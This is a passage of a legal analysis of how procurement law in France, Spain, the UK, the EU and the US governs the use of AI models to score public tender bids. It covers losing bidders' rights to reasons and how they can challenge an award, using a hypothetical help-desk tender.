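The 2018 ruling concerned personal data, so it applies to companies' bids only by analogy. A separate duty in the Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration also protects companies and probably applies directly. If an individual decision rests on an algorithm, the authority must say so in the decision. On request, it must also disclose how much the algorithm contributed, the data used and their sources, the parameters and their weights as applied to the person concerned, and the operations performed. A letter rejecting a bid seems to be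 an individual decision, but no court appears to have applied this duty to bid scoring.

Under French procurement law, when a city runs a formal procedure for a contract above the EU thresholds, a tender committee of elected local politicians chooses the winner. A model could prepare the committee's papers but could not take its place. Central government has no equivalent committee, so its buyers depend more on the general rules.

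French courts also examine scoring methods. In *Commune de Belleville-sur-Loire* (2014), the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that a method is unlawful if it deprives the criteria of their effect or neutralises their weights, so that the best bid may not come first. A losing bidder could use this ruling to challenge a model whose quality scores are so close together that price has too much influence.

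### Spain

Spain's Public Sector Contracts Act (Law 9/2017) makes the clearest distinction between criteria that an authority can score automatically with a formula and those that depend on a value judgment. If the value-judgment criteria carry more weight, a committee of at least three qualified experts, or a specialised technical body, must assess them. The help-desk tender, with 60 points for staffing plans and 40 for price, would need such a committee or body. The authority must also finish scoring these criteria before it applies the formulas, so that the prices do not influence the evaluators.

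The Act allows computers to score bids in a simplified procedure for works below €80,000 and most goods and services below €60,000. This procedure may use only criteria that are scored by formula, and it excludes services of an intellectual nature. Kazakhstan makes a similar distinction between its rating-point tenders and its committees.

Article 41 of Law 40/2015, the general law on automated administration, applies directly to public authorities and supplements the procurement rules. It defines an automated action as one in which no public employee has directly intervened. Before using such a system, the administration must name the body responsible for its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body that answers for the result if someone challenges it. The article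 does not limit automation to non-discretionary decisions, so the expert committee is the more important safeguard for quality scores.

Transparency law may provide a right to the source code. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The government had refused on grounds that included intellectual property and security. The case concerned a social benefit, but a losing bidder could cite it by analogy against an authority that keeps a scoring formula secret. The argument is weaker if a private supplier owns the software, because the state controls BOSCO.

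### United Kingdom

British procurement law no longer follows the EU directives. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, does not mention AI in evaluation and has no equivalent of Italy's requirement for a human contribution or Spain's for an expert committee. The Act requires the contracting authority to assess the bids against published criteria. An authority might argue that it is still assessing the bids when it uses a tool it chose and configured, but no court seems to have tested this argument.

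Government guidance partly fills the gap but does not bind authorities as the Act does. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. Procurement Policy Note 017, from the same year, is mostly about bidders. It lets authorities ask whether a company used AI to write its bid, but they may use the answer only for information, not for scoring.

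Central government must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, including tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect. Bid scoring could well fall under this requirement. But the standard is government policy, not a statute, and it does not oblige local councils to publish anything, so a city could use a model to run the help-desk tender without publishing a record.

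The Act is much more specific about what losing bidders must receive. Before the authority signs the contract, it must send an assessment summary to every company whose bid it assessed. The summary gives the company's score on each criterion and explains it by reference to the bid. It also covers the winning bid, apart from confidential information. The standstill then lasts at least eight working days, and a company that sues during that period can automatically block the contract. The authority must also keep records that explain its material decisions, generally for three years.

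A British judge may examine the scoring of bids in detail, as the best-known British scoring case shows. In *EnergySolutions v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2016), four groups competed for a contract worth about £6 billion to clean up old nuclear sites. The winner scored 86.48%, and the group that included EnergySolutions came second with 85.42%. The High Court went through the disputed scores one by one, with the evaluators as witnesses, and found manifest errors. With correct scores, EnergySolutions' group would have won. The court also found that the authority should have disqualified the winner for failing mandatory requirements, and had altered its evaluation to avoid doing so.

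The judge strongly criticised the missing records, which included shredded notes. In 2017, the authority agreed to pay £97.3 million to settle the claims of EnergySolutions and its partner, Bechtel.

An AI system that logs every input and output would keep a better record than a panel that shreds its notes. However, a court can ask a human evaluator why a bid lost a point. A model asked the same question would generate a new explanation, because it has no memory of the original scoring.

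An authority's notes must also record the reasons for its scores. In 2018, the High Court set aside Lancashire County Council's decision to award a contract for children's health services to Virgin Care. The panel had discussed the bids and agreed on scores, but its notes did not adequately show why it gave those scores. An authority that averages the scores from nine runs of a model could have a similar problem, because it would have nine explanations, some of which may contradict each other, and none that explains the average.

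## What must a losing bidder in Europe be told, and how can it challenge the award?

In the European Union, a contracting authority must tell a losing bidder why it lost and what made the winning bid better. The bidder may then have only ten days to challenge the award before the authority can sign the contract. The same rules apply when a model scores the bids. No EU court seems to have ruled yet on reasons that a model wrote. Judgments on human evaluators suggest that a bare score is not enough, and that an explanation generated afterwards is little better.

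### From the letter to the review body

Suppose the city in the help-desk tender is in an EU country and sends its letters electronically on 1 March. B learns that it scored 91.36 points and lost to A, which scored 92.00. Article 55 of Directive 2014/24/EU requires the city to announce the result as soon as possible. If B asks in writing, the city has up to 15 days to explain why it rejected B's bid, name the winner and describe the "characteristics and relative advantages" of the winning bid.

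B can't wait that long, because if it asks on 2 March, the reply may arrive on 17 March, five days after the city became free to sign. The Remedies Directive therefore requires the award letter to summarise the same reasons. B may have to decide from that summary alone whether to pay for a lawyer.

| Step | Time limit in EU law | In B's case |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill | At least 10 days after an electronic notice | The city may sign from 12 March |
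| Reply to a written request for reasons | At most 15 days | 17 March, if B asks on 2 March |
| Application for review of the award | Set by national law, at least 10 days | 11 March, or later |
| Application to have a signed contract declared ineffective | Set by national law, at least 30 days after the city reports the signing with reasons, otherwise at least six months after signing | 5 September or later, if the city signed on 5 March and told nobody |
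| Claim for damages | Set by national law | Varies |

Some countries require B to complain to the city first. The city then cannot sign the contract until at least ten days after it has replied electronically. This suits B well because it can point to the weekend cover on page 40 of its bid and read the city's answer before deciding whether to take the complaint further.

If B applies to an independent review body on 10 March, the city can't sign until that body has ruled, at least on interim measures. National law may let the body refuse a longer suspension when it would do more harm than good, for example if the city would have no IT support in the meantime. If the body refuses, B can still pursue its other claims.

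If B's challenge succeeds, the body sets the award aside, but B doesn't necessarily get the contract. In the Lithuanian case behind *Klaipėdos regiono atliekų tvarkymo centras* (C-927/19, 2021), a tender for waste collection, the appeal court cancelled the ranking and ordered a fresh evaluation. B could lose again if the same model did the fresh evaluation. Suppose B deserves 56 quality points when page 40 is taken into account, and so should win by 0.36. If each of the model's scores has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, B would still lose about four times in ten. B should therefore ask the body to rule that the method was flawed, as well as the score.

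### After the city signs

If B does nothing by 11 March and the city signs the next day, national law may limit B to damages. B has a better chance of undoing the contract if the city signed during the standstill or while a review was pending. But the early signing must have prevented B from challenging the award beforehand, and the city must also have broken another procurement rule in a way that affected B's chances of winning. Overlooking page 40 could well meet the second condition, since one point decides this contract.

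Even then, the review body may keep the contract in force for overriding reasons of general interest. The cost of running a new tender or changing supplier doesn't count as one. If the contract stays in force, the city must face a fine or a shorter contract instead.

The Remedies Directive leaves most of the rules on damages to national law, which may require B to have the award set aside before claiming damages. In *Stadt Graz* (C-314/09, 2010), the Court of Justice ruled that a bidder's right to damages cannot depend on the authority being at fault, so the city can't avoid liability by blaming the software.

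B still has to show what it lost, which is hard if the model might have picked either bidder. A court could compensate B for the lost chance of winning the contract. If B had a 60% chance and that contract would have earned it €50,000, the chance was worth €30,000. In *INGSTEEL* (C-547/22, 2024), the Court held that national law may not rule out such compensation altogether for a bidder that an authority unlawfully excluded.

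B may also learn only months later that a model scored its bid, because EU procurement law does not specifically require the city to say so. The Court repeated in *Antea Polska* (C-54/21, 2022) that the time for a challenge starts only when the bidder knew, or ought to have known, of the breach. But the six-month limit for challenging a signed contract can run out before then. Damages claims are treated differently, as Sanchez-Graells explains in *CJEU decouples limitation periods for award challenges and for damages actions*. In *MedEval* (C-166/14, 2015), the case he discusses, the Court rejected an Austrian rule that barred damages claims six months after the award even if the bidder could not have known about the breach.

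### What reasons are enough when a model wrote the score?

Suppose the city's letter gives only the quality scores, 55 out of 60 for B and 52 for A. B can check the addition, but it cannot tell whether the model found the weekend cover. The letter also does not meet the wording of Article 55, because a score does not describe any characteristic of A's bid. In *Antea Polska*, the Court linked the duty to give reasons to the right to a review, because a bidder without enough information to spot an error cannot use that right.

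The General Court, the EU court that hears disputes over the EU institutions' own tenders, has annulled decisions in cases about the duty to state reasons. In one case, the European Aviation Safety Agency had ranked a bidder second or third for several contracts, and the court annulled some of those rankings, as Sanchez-Graells reports in *Duty to state reasons for the ranking of tenders in public procurement*.

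The city should also include the scores. In *EUIPO v European Dynamics Luxembourg* (C-376/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice held that an authority must score each criterion or sub-criterion that has a weight in the tender documents, although it need not attach points to every positive or negative comment.

Now suppose the city kept only the scores. When B complains, an official pastes B's bid into the model and asks it to explain the 55. The model has no record of the original scoring but will still produce a fluent answer, perhaps that the plan is solid and lacks only detail on handovers between shifts. B could test this by asking the same model to justify a score of 51 or 58. If it gives equally confident reasons for those, its explanation of the 55 is very weak evidence of why B received that score.

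EU law generally discourages giving reasons late, even for decisions made by people. In *Michel v Parliament* (195/80, 1981), a recruitment case, the Court held that an institution must in principle give its reasons together with its decision, and can't make up for missing reasons by supplying them in court. That rule binds the EU institutions, while national law largely determines how far a city may add to its reasons during a review. Article 55 allows the city to send fuller reasons after the award, but these must be the reasons for the rejection, so the city must already have had them when it rejected the bid.

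Human evaluators rationalise too, as a defender of the city could point out. Panels often agree on a score first and write the justification afterwards, and nobody can prove that the notes match what the evaluators were thinking. Their reasons are therefore not a perfect record, but the panel members at least read the bid and took part in the decision.

Late text can also give B a new ground of challenge. If the generated letter praises A for having an office near the city hall, and the tender documents do not mention offices, B can argue that the city applied a secret criterion. Sanchez-Graells writes in *Tender evaluation & risk of illegally introducing new award criteria via comments* that losing bidders already use human evaluators' comments this way. An official who sends such a letter without reading it may undermine an otherwise sound decision.

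A finding recorded during the evaluation and tied to passages in the bid is much better. The letter might say that B offers cover on weekdays from 7:00 to 19:00 (page 12) and none at weekends, while A offers cover on Saturdays. B would see any mistake within minutes and could prove it with a single page. If the finding were correct, B might decide not to sue.

Such a letter would probably satisfy Article 55. The city could strengthen it by scoring B's bid many times with and without the weekend cover, and reporting how much the average score falls without it.

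### Can B see the winning bid?

To judge whether A's 52 points were fair, B wants to read A's staffing plan. A will object that a competitor could copy it in the next tender. In *Klaipėdos*, the Court of Justice held that an authority can't simply accept a bidder's claim that information is confidential, because the bidder has to demonstrate it. Under the same ruling, if the authority withholds A's plan, it must give reasons and, as far as possible, tell B the essential content in a neutral form. It can write a summary or ask A for a version without the sensitive parts.

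*Antea Polska* applied this to a tender quite similar to B's. A Polish water authority had bought environmental planning for river basins, with quality criteria worth 60% of the points. A losing group of bidders complained that it could not see most of what its rivals had submitted. The Polish appeal body asked the Court whether authorities could routinely accept claims of confidentiality, and the Court said no. It distinguished between types of information:

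- A bidder can't generally keep its past contracts and references secret.
- The names of proposed experts may be confidential if there is a real commercial reason, but rivals must at least learn the essentials of the team's qualifications and size.
- The description of how the bidder would do the work may have commercial value, but rivals must still get its essential content.

The Court also rejected the opposite extreme, a law that would require authorities to publish everything except trade secrets. They must also be able to protect other legitimate commercial interests.

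The city therefore can't send B the model's full output on A's bid without checking it. An output that quotes A's bid to support each finding is good evidence but may reveal A's methods. The city should keep the complete output for the review body and give B a summary, for example that A names a substitute for every shift. If a model writes the summary, an official should compare it with the complete output, because an omission could hide the error that B is looking for.

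When the city refuses access, the review court must be able to see the confidential material and decide for itself whether the refusal was justified. If the city wrongly withheld something and this deprived B of an effective challenge, the court may correct this during the case if national law allows. Otherwise it must annul the award or let B bring a new challenge, with the time limit starting only when B has the missing information.

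### Can the software supplier keep its method secret?

The supplier may also object to disclosure, because its instructions to the model are part of what it sells. The closest judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), which concerns an individual's rights under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found she could not afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, sent information that suggested her credit standing was very good.

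The Court held that the company had to give her an intelligible explanation, however complex the system was, and to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had reported to her. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Her case shows the risk of preparing an explanation separately from the decision, because the explanation she received pointed to the opposite result.

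Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case.

The GDPR doesn't protect B if it is a limited company, but B can reach a similar result through *Klaipėdos*, which rests on the right to an effective remedy and applies to companies. Under that judgment, too, a judge sees the secret material and decides what the other side may learn. The case concerned secrets in a rival's bid, so B would have to argue that a supplier's secrets deserve no stronger protection. That argument seems reasonable because the city chose to base its decision on the supplier's product.

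Showing a judge the secret scoring method helps less when the method is a language model than when it is a formula. The judge would learn more from the model's instructions and recorded outputs than from the model itself, and could ask an expert to run the model again.

### What is a manifest error?

EU courts give authorities broad discretion in comparing bids. They check whether the authority followed the rules, gave adequate reasons, got the facts right and did not misuse its powers. They overturn the assessment only for a manifest error, which is one plain enough to make the assessment implausible. A judge cannot change a score just because they would have given B another point. National courts use their own versions of this test, and some are stricter.

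B's chances therefore depend heavily on how it frames its complaint:

| B's complaint | What the court examines |
|---|---|
| The model overlooked the weekend cover on page 40 | A fact, which the court can check |
| The instructions rewarded an office near the city hall | A rule on published criteria, which the court can enforce |
| The model prefers whichever bid it reads first | Equal treatment, which the court can enforce if B has evidence |
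| The staffing plan deserved 56 points instead of 55 | A judgment, which stands unless the error is manifest |

Rejecting a bid too mechanically can also be a manifest error. Sanchez-Graells's *CJEU offers clarification on identification and assessment of conflicts of interest* cites General Court rulings that rejecting an ambiguous bid without asking the bidder may be unlawful if the ambiguity probably has a simple explanation and the authority could easily clear it up. An evaluation system that discards a bid over a contradictory date without asking the bidder could easily break this rule. But authorities don't have to ask about every ambiguity, and a bidder may not use its answer to improve its offer.

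### Should judges defer to a machine?

It is reasonable to argue that courts should treat a model's score like a panel's. The discretion belongs to the authority, which chose the criteria and the tool and remains responsible for the result. Using a model does not make judges any better at scoring staffing plans themselves. Human evaluators also disagree widely, as the studies of grant reviewers found. If judges rescored every bid that a model had assessed, the courts would in effect choose the winner, which would favour bidders with better lawyers.

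The argument against is that judges defer because the authority has expertise and has examined the bids carefully. In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), the European Commission had refused duty-free import of a Japanese electron microscope on the advice of a group of experts. The Court found the decision invalid, partly because the group lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. It held that procedural guarantees, including the duty to examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, matter even more when an authority has discretion.

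An official who adopts a model's score without reading the bid has not used any expertise of their own, so whether the city has examined the bid carefully depends entirely on the model. A court should at least ask what evidence the city had that the model could do this task, as the Court of Justice asked what the microscope experts knew.

Manifest-error review also works poorly for random mistakes. If a model gives B 54 points on one run and 56 on the next, both scores may be plausible, so neither is a manifest error, even though the choice between them decides who wins the contract. A human panel may be just as inconsistent, but an expert can rerun a stored model, so the court no longer has to treat the model's first score as the best available evidence.

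Judges should probably defer to officials' judgment, but not to the model's scores. If officials read both plans, considered the model's findings and decided that B's deserved 55, a judge should respect that as usual. If the city relied on the model alone, the judge should examine closely whether it had been tested, whether it scored both bids in the same way and whether its scores were stable enough to separate them. *Antea Polska* gives B some support. The Court stressed that criteria worth 60% of the points must be clear enough to guarantee an objective comparison and avoid arbitrary treatment. It was discussing how authorities write their criteria, but clear criteria do little to prevent arbitrary treatment if the scoring is close to random.

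### What if the model seems biased?

B will rarely be able to prove that a model favoured A. In *eVigilo* (C-538/13, 2015), the Court of Justice dealt with a similar difficulty over human experts. A company that lost a Lithuanian tender complained that specialists named in the winning bid worked at the same university as three of the six experts who evaluated the bids. In passages quoted by Sanchez-Graells, the Court held that the losing bidder did not have to prove actual bias, because it generally has no access to the evidence. If it presents objective evidence that calls an expert's impartiality into question, the authority must examine all the relevant circumstances.

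The authority can't pass this duty on to the experts it appoints. It remains responsible for complying with EU law, as the Supreme Court of Lithuania notes in its summary of the judgment. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't be able to pass the duty on to a software supplier.

*eVigilo* applies most easily when a person or company behind the model has an interest in the result. Suppose A's help desk would run on a language model from the same developer as the one that scored the bids, so the developer would earn money if A won. That doesn't prove anyone adjusted the scoring, just as working at the same university didn't prove bias in *eVigilo*. But B's evidence should be enough to make the city investigate who could change the model or its instructions, and whether anyone did.

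A model can also favour A when nobody has a conflict of interest, for example because it gives higher scores to text written by another model. The analogy with *eVigilo* is weaker here, because that case is about conflicts of interest and a statistical tendency is not one. But the Court based the duty to investigate on equal treatment and on the bidder's lack of access to evidence, and both reasons apply to a model. A general study showing that language models can be biased should not be enough, or every losing bidder could demand an investigation. A sensible threshold would be a published test showing bias in the same model, together with a sign that the bias could have mattered in this tender. B would meet it if, for example, a published test showed that the model favours the first text it is given and the city always entered A's bid first.

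The city could then score the bids again, several times in the original order and several times in reverse. If A wins in both orders, the suspicion largely disappears. If not, B has its evidence of unequal treatment.

Under *eVigilo*, national law determines whether an award can stand when bias in the evaluation did not affect the outcome. If human experts scored the bids, working out whether bias affected the outcome often means guessing how an impartial colleague would have scored them. The contracting authority can estimate the effect of bias in an AI model if the model has been stored.

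## Do United States rules allow AI to evaluate proposals?

Federal agencies in the United States may use AI to help evaluate proposals, as long as an official makes the award decision and can give reasons for it. This follows from rules written for people. No federal procurement rule covers AI in evaluation, and industry and legal experts were still asking for one in October 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The White House has a general policy on government AI, but people disagree about whether its strictest duties apply to evaluating proposals. State purchases, such as those in Ohio and Georgia, follow state law.

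### The rulebook during its overhaul

The federal rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since an executive order of April 2025. Agencies are already using the new text, although the formal rulemaking is not finished. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025) told staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, to start using the new text instead of the codified one on 3 November 2025. Nearly all agencies have adopted similar deviations, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

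Meanwhile, the formal rulemaking continues. In June 2026, the FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the regulation, invited comments on the paperwork required by a proposed rule that includes Part 7, on planning. Part 15, on negotiated purchases, followed in September, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. For now, the same rule can therefore have two numbers. The table uses the comparison of Part 15 in Edwards's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*.

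| Subject | Codified FAR | Overhauled FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the decision | 15.303 | 15.201 |
| How to evaluate proposals | 15.305 | 15.202 |
| The award decision | 15.308 | 15.205 |
| Work that contractors may not do | Subpart 7.5 | Subpart 7.5 |

### An official has to decide

The FAR calls the official who chooses the winner the source selection authority (SSA). The codified text of *15.308 Source selection decision* requires the SSA to compare the proposals against all the criteria in the solicitation (the tender documents). The SSA may use "reports and analyses prepared by others", but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The SSA must also document the reasons for the decision, including why any extra benefits are worth a higher price, but doesn't have to quantify the tradeoff. Koses's list of changes to Part 15 doesn't include any changes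 to this rule, though the list is not exhaustive.

The rule allows AI-assisted evaluation, because the official can use a report that includes a model's summary or suggested rating. The rule does not mention software, but in practice it rules out automated awards in negotiated purchases. FAR 15.303 makes the contracting officer the source selection authority unless the head of the agency appoints "another individual". If software chose the winner instead of an official, nobody would have exercised the judgment that 15.308 requires.

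It is less clear how much of the work the official can delegate. In *Peraton*, a contracting officer at the Social Security Administration left most of the work on the award summary to a contract specialist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides bid protests, still accepted the decision as the officer's own because the specialist had worked under the officer's direction and supervision, according to PubKGroup's *CO Delegated Much of the Source Selection Work*.

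An agency could cite *Peraton* if a model drafted its award summary. The comparison is fairly strong if the official read the proposals, checked the draft and corrected it, but weak if the official signed the draft unread, because supervision made the specialist's work acceptable in that case.

### Why a higher score is not enough

GAO does not let agencies choose a winner simply by comparing totals. In *R&K Enterprise Solutions*, the Air Force received nine proposals for training and administrative services, three of them eligible for award. R&K offered a lower price than a rival with a higher technical score, but the Air Force decided that the rival's technical superiority justified its higher price. The award decision did not mention R&K's proposal.

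GAO upheld R&K's protest and recommended a new decision. PubKGroup's *How Did the Agency Flub this Best-Value Tradeoff?* explains that GAO held it unreasonable to apply point scores mechanically, without any qualitative assessment of the proposals. GAO rejected R&K's complaints about the scores themselves.

If a federal agency had run the help-desk tender as a tradeoff, its official would have had to compare the two offers and explain whether B's better staffing plan was worth another 100,000. Reporting that A won by 92.00 points to 91.36 would not have been enough. The official could have decided that the plan was worth the extra money and chosen B despite its lower total.

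This is a serious obstacle to a formula like the one in Kazakhstan's rating-point tenders, but a smaller one to a language model, which can write a page on the merits of each staffing plan as easily as it can produce a score. Such a page would supply the qualitative comparison missing in *R&K*, but the agency would still have to show that the official had considered it and agreed with it.

Some solicitations don't involve a tradeoff. Under the "lowest price technically acceptable" approach, the cheapest proposal that meets the requirements wins. The overhaul also added an approach called "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price". Under that approach, an AI's technical ratings could nearly decide the award, much as quality points do in Europe, so an error in them would matter more.

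### The ban on contracting out government decisions

Subpart 7.5 of the FAR bars agencies from paying contractors to perform "inherently governmental functions", work that the government must do itself. These functions include awarding contracts, approving evaluation criteria and voting on a source selection board. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a comparison of the two texts, shows that the overhaul shortened the wording but kept these items.

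The subpart applies to contracts for services, so it doesn't cover a model that an agency's staff run on the agency's own computers, whatever the model decides. It would cover a company that the agency hired to evaluate proposals with its own model.

Even that company could help evaluate proposals, because the subpart generally allows contractors to assist with the technical evaluation and to vote on a "source evaluation board", as distinct from a source selection board. If a contractor's employees may help rate proposals, there is no obvious reason why its software may not.

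However, the agency must determine in writing that the contractor will not perform any inherently governmental function, with emphasis on how far the work restricts officials' discretion. A company should fail this test if its model ranks proposals that the official never reads, even if the official signs the award. Before seeking outside advice and assistance in evaluating proposals, the agency must also determine that the government has too few trained people available to evaluate them. It is unclear whether a software subscription counts as such assistance.

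### The White House policy on high-impact AI

Officials' use of AI is also subject to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memo, usually called M-25-21, encourages agencies to adopt AI quickly but sets stricter duties for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six listed interests. The memo's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the memo does not cover most rule-based evaluation.

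An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, and the tests must reflect the results it expects in practice. If the agency cannot access the model's code or data, it can query the system and study the answers. This method is more practical for commercial language models than Italy's requirement of access to the source code. EU law does not require such testing for ordinary bid scoring.

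The agency must also write an impact assessment and have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it. An official must sign to accept the remaining risk. After that, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight, and give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The agency can adapt an existing appeal process, so the bid protest might be enough. Where appropriate, users and the public must be able to comment on the system.

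Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. The memo exempts small, short pilots that the agency's chief AI officer has approved, and that officer can waive individual requirements for other systems. The memo also states that it creates no rights for the public. A losing bidder therefore probably can't win a protest just by showing that the agency ignored the memo, and would also need to show a breach of procurement law or the solicitation.

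### Is evaluating a proposal high-impact?

The lawyer David Timm wrote in *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (July 2026) that there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact. He reasons that a model may disqualify a proposal, rank it or assign it strengths and weaknesses, all of which affect who gets the contract. Timm represents contractors in bid protests, so his clients would benefit from stricter duties on agencies.

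His argument about the first half of the definition is strong in some cases. If officials reject a proposal because a model found a requirement unmet, and nobody checks the finding, the model's output is surely a principal basis for the rejection. If the model only helps evaluators find the right page, its output probably isn't a principal basis. Adding a human signature doesn't settle the question, because under the memo a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in *SCHUFA*.

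The second half is harder for him. Timm describes the effect as one on "contractors and government spending", and neither is among the six interests:

| Interest listed in the memo | Does an award decision affect it? |
|---|---|
| Civil rights, civil liberties or privacy | Rarely, since losing a competition does not normally affect any of these |
| Access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs | Perhaps, if a program for small firms reserves the contract for them |
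| Access to critical government resources or services | Arguably, if contract money counts as a critical resource |
| Human health and safety | Depends on the purchase: more likely for ambulances than for office chairs |
| Critical infrastructure or public safety | Depends on the purchase |
| Strategic assets or resources, such as high-value property and classified information | Depends on the purchase |

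The third interest is the best argument for covering every award. The memo protects the access of an "individual or entity", so companies count, and a federal contract may provide most of a company's income. But a bidder is trying to sell to the government, which is different from depending on it for a critical service. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Awarding contracts is not on the list, although the memo says the list is not exhaustive. The closest item concerns requests for critical federal services, processes and benefits, such as loans and public housing.

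Timm's conclusion is therefore too broad. An AI that effectively chooses the supplier of an emergency call system is probably high-impact, while one that does the same for an ordinary help desk may not be. The Office of Management and Budget could remove the doubt by adding procurement to the list. In the meantime, an agency would be sensible to test its model in either case, because an inaccurate score can lead it to choose a worse supplier.

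M-25-21 applies to military departments, and exempts the Defense Department only from publishing an AI strategy and an inventory of its AI uses. Timm writes that the department is exempt from M-25-21 and from a companion memo on buying AI, which is wrong for M-25-21. If the department uses high-impact AI to evaluate proposals, it has to test and monitor that AI like any other agency. M-25-21 has separate exceptions for intelligence agencies and for AI that forms part of a national security system, but an unclassified tool for routine purchases would probably not qualify.

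### What agencies report using

Federal agencies use much of their purchasing AI for tasks other than evaluating proposals. In a 2023 pilot, for example, the Department of Homeland Security used AI to find companies that could meet a requirement, which cut the time needed from more than ten hours to two and a half, according to the National Law Review.

GSA's CALI comes closer to evaluation. The same article describes it as a machine-learning tool that compares proposals with the solicitation in four areas: format, forms, the standard statements that companies make about themselves, and the requirements. The first three mostly have a right answer, but checking requirements can be harder because a company may show that it meets one using different words or on an unexpected page. The article predates M-25-21, so GSA may since have changed the tool or stopped using it.

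A wrong finding from such a tool doesn't have to lead to a proposal's rejection. Under the overhauled Part 15, the contracting officer can ask a company about an apparent error or omission at any time before the award. But the officer doesn't have to ask, and the company may not use its answer to supply something material that was missing. So the officer needs to check whether the item is actually missing before rejecting the proposal.

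The main public source on newer tools is the inventory of AI uses that M-25-21 requires most agencies to publish each year. Timm counted more than 50 uses of generative AI or similar technology in procurement or administration in the civilian agencies' 2026 inventories. Only one was labelled high-impact by its agency, a Department of Veterans Affairs system for deciding claims and making financial decisions, which doesn't sound like proposal evaluation.

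The count is weak evidence that agencies are breaking the memo's rules on proposal evaluation, because it includes administrative tools and many procurement tools only help to draft documents. One of Timm's examples, a system at the Department of Health and Human Services for "assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents", is clearly relevant. Whether it is high-impact depends on how much of the evaluators' reasoning it supplies and on what the department is buying, and neither is clear from its name.

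Timm's evidence on the consequences of the high-impact label is stronger. The Department of Veterans Affairs says its procurement tools perform automated compliance checks and help draft and analyse documents. It did not label this use high-impact, and Timm reports that the tools had no independent review or ongoing monitoring and that there was no training for their operators. In June 2026 the department's inspector general criticised it for not labelling its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact, but that report was about clinical use. A May 2026 report on the Department of Agriculture found weak controls over approved AI and a greater risk that staff would use unapproved tools. An inventory would not list those tools, and a losing bidder would be unlikely to discover them.

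A company also can't learn from the inventories whether AI evaluated its proposal. Timm argues that the two memos require civilian agencies to disclose high-impact uses in the solicitation, but M-25-21 contains no such duty. According to Timm, only the Defense Department has warned in solicitations that generative AI might evaluate proposals, and only in a handful of them. GSA has proposed a clause that would require contractors to disclose the AI they use to perform contracts, with no matching duty for GSA.

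### The Special Operations Command notice

In one of the Defense Department solicitations, the US Special Operations Command said it might use AI to summarise proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Officials alone would make "all final evaluation judgments and source selection decisions", according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, an article from Timm's law firm. The command also promised that the government would keep all inherently governmental functions, so it applied that idea to software even though subpart 7.5 restricts only contractors.

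This arrangement formally fits 15.308, because an official makes the decision and may use analyses prepared by others. Burr & Forman object that an award involving a tradeoff rests essentially entirely on strengths and weaknesses. If the AI's list left out B's weekend cover, reserving the final decision for an official would help only if someone also read the proposals, and the passages Burr & Forman quote contain no commitment to do that.

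The notice also described the AI as "an output-only system" and stated, "Any generated report data is not saved." The command may still be able to document its decision, since 15.308 requires a record of the official's reasons and does not mention preliminary analyses. But if the tool is high-impact, not saving its reports would make it hard to monitor, and under M-25-21 agencies should make such systems traceable where possible.

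Deletion also makes it harder for a losing bidder to prove that the AI made a mistake. The company Salient CRGT dropped its claim that an agency had relied on AI instead of its evaluators, seemingly for lack of evidence. Burr & Forman suggest that losing bidders use the debriefing, in which the agency explains its decision, to ask how much it used AI.

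## How have United States bid protests over AI evaluation fared?

No company seems to have won a bid protest in the United States by showing that an agency misused AI to evaluate proposals. Timm wrote in July 2026 that no protest had reached a decision on the merits of that question. Salient CRGT had raised the issue and then dropped it. At the end of July, TRAX International raised it in a lawsuit over an Army contract worth about $450 million. The court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December.

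A protest that didn't involve AI is the best guide to how such a case might go. In January 2026, SOS International (SOSi) got an award overturned because of an error very similar to the one in TRAX's evaluation. TRAX's protest failed four months later. The outcomes differed largely because of what the official in each case had written when choosing the winner.

### Where a losing company can protest

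A company can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO is usually faster and cheaper. It can only recommend a remedy, such as a new evaluation, but agencies almost always follow its recommendations. The court can order an agency to stop. A company that loses at GAO can still go to court, as TRAX did, and the court is not bound by GAO's decision.

Only a GAO protest brings the automatic stay, and only if GAO notifies the agency within 10 days of the award or within five days of the date the agency offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later. In court, the company has to persuade a judge to grant an injunction.

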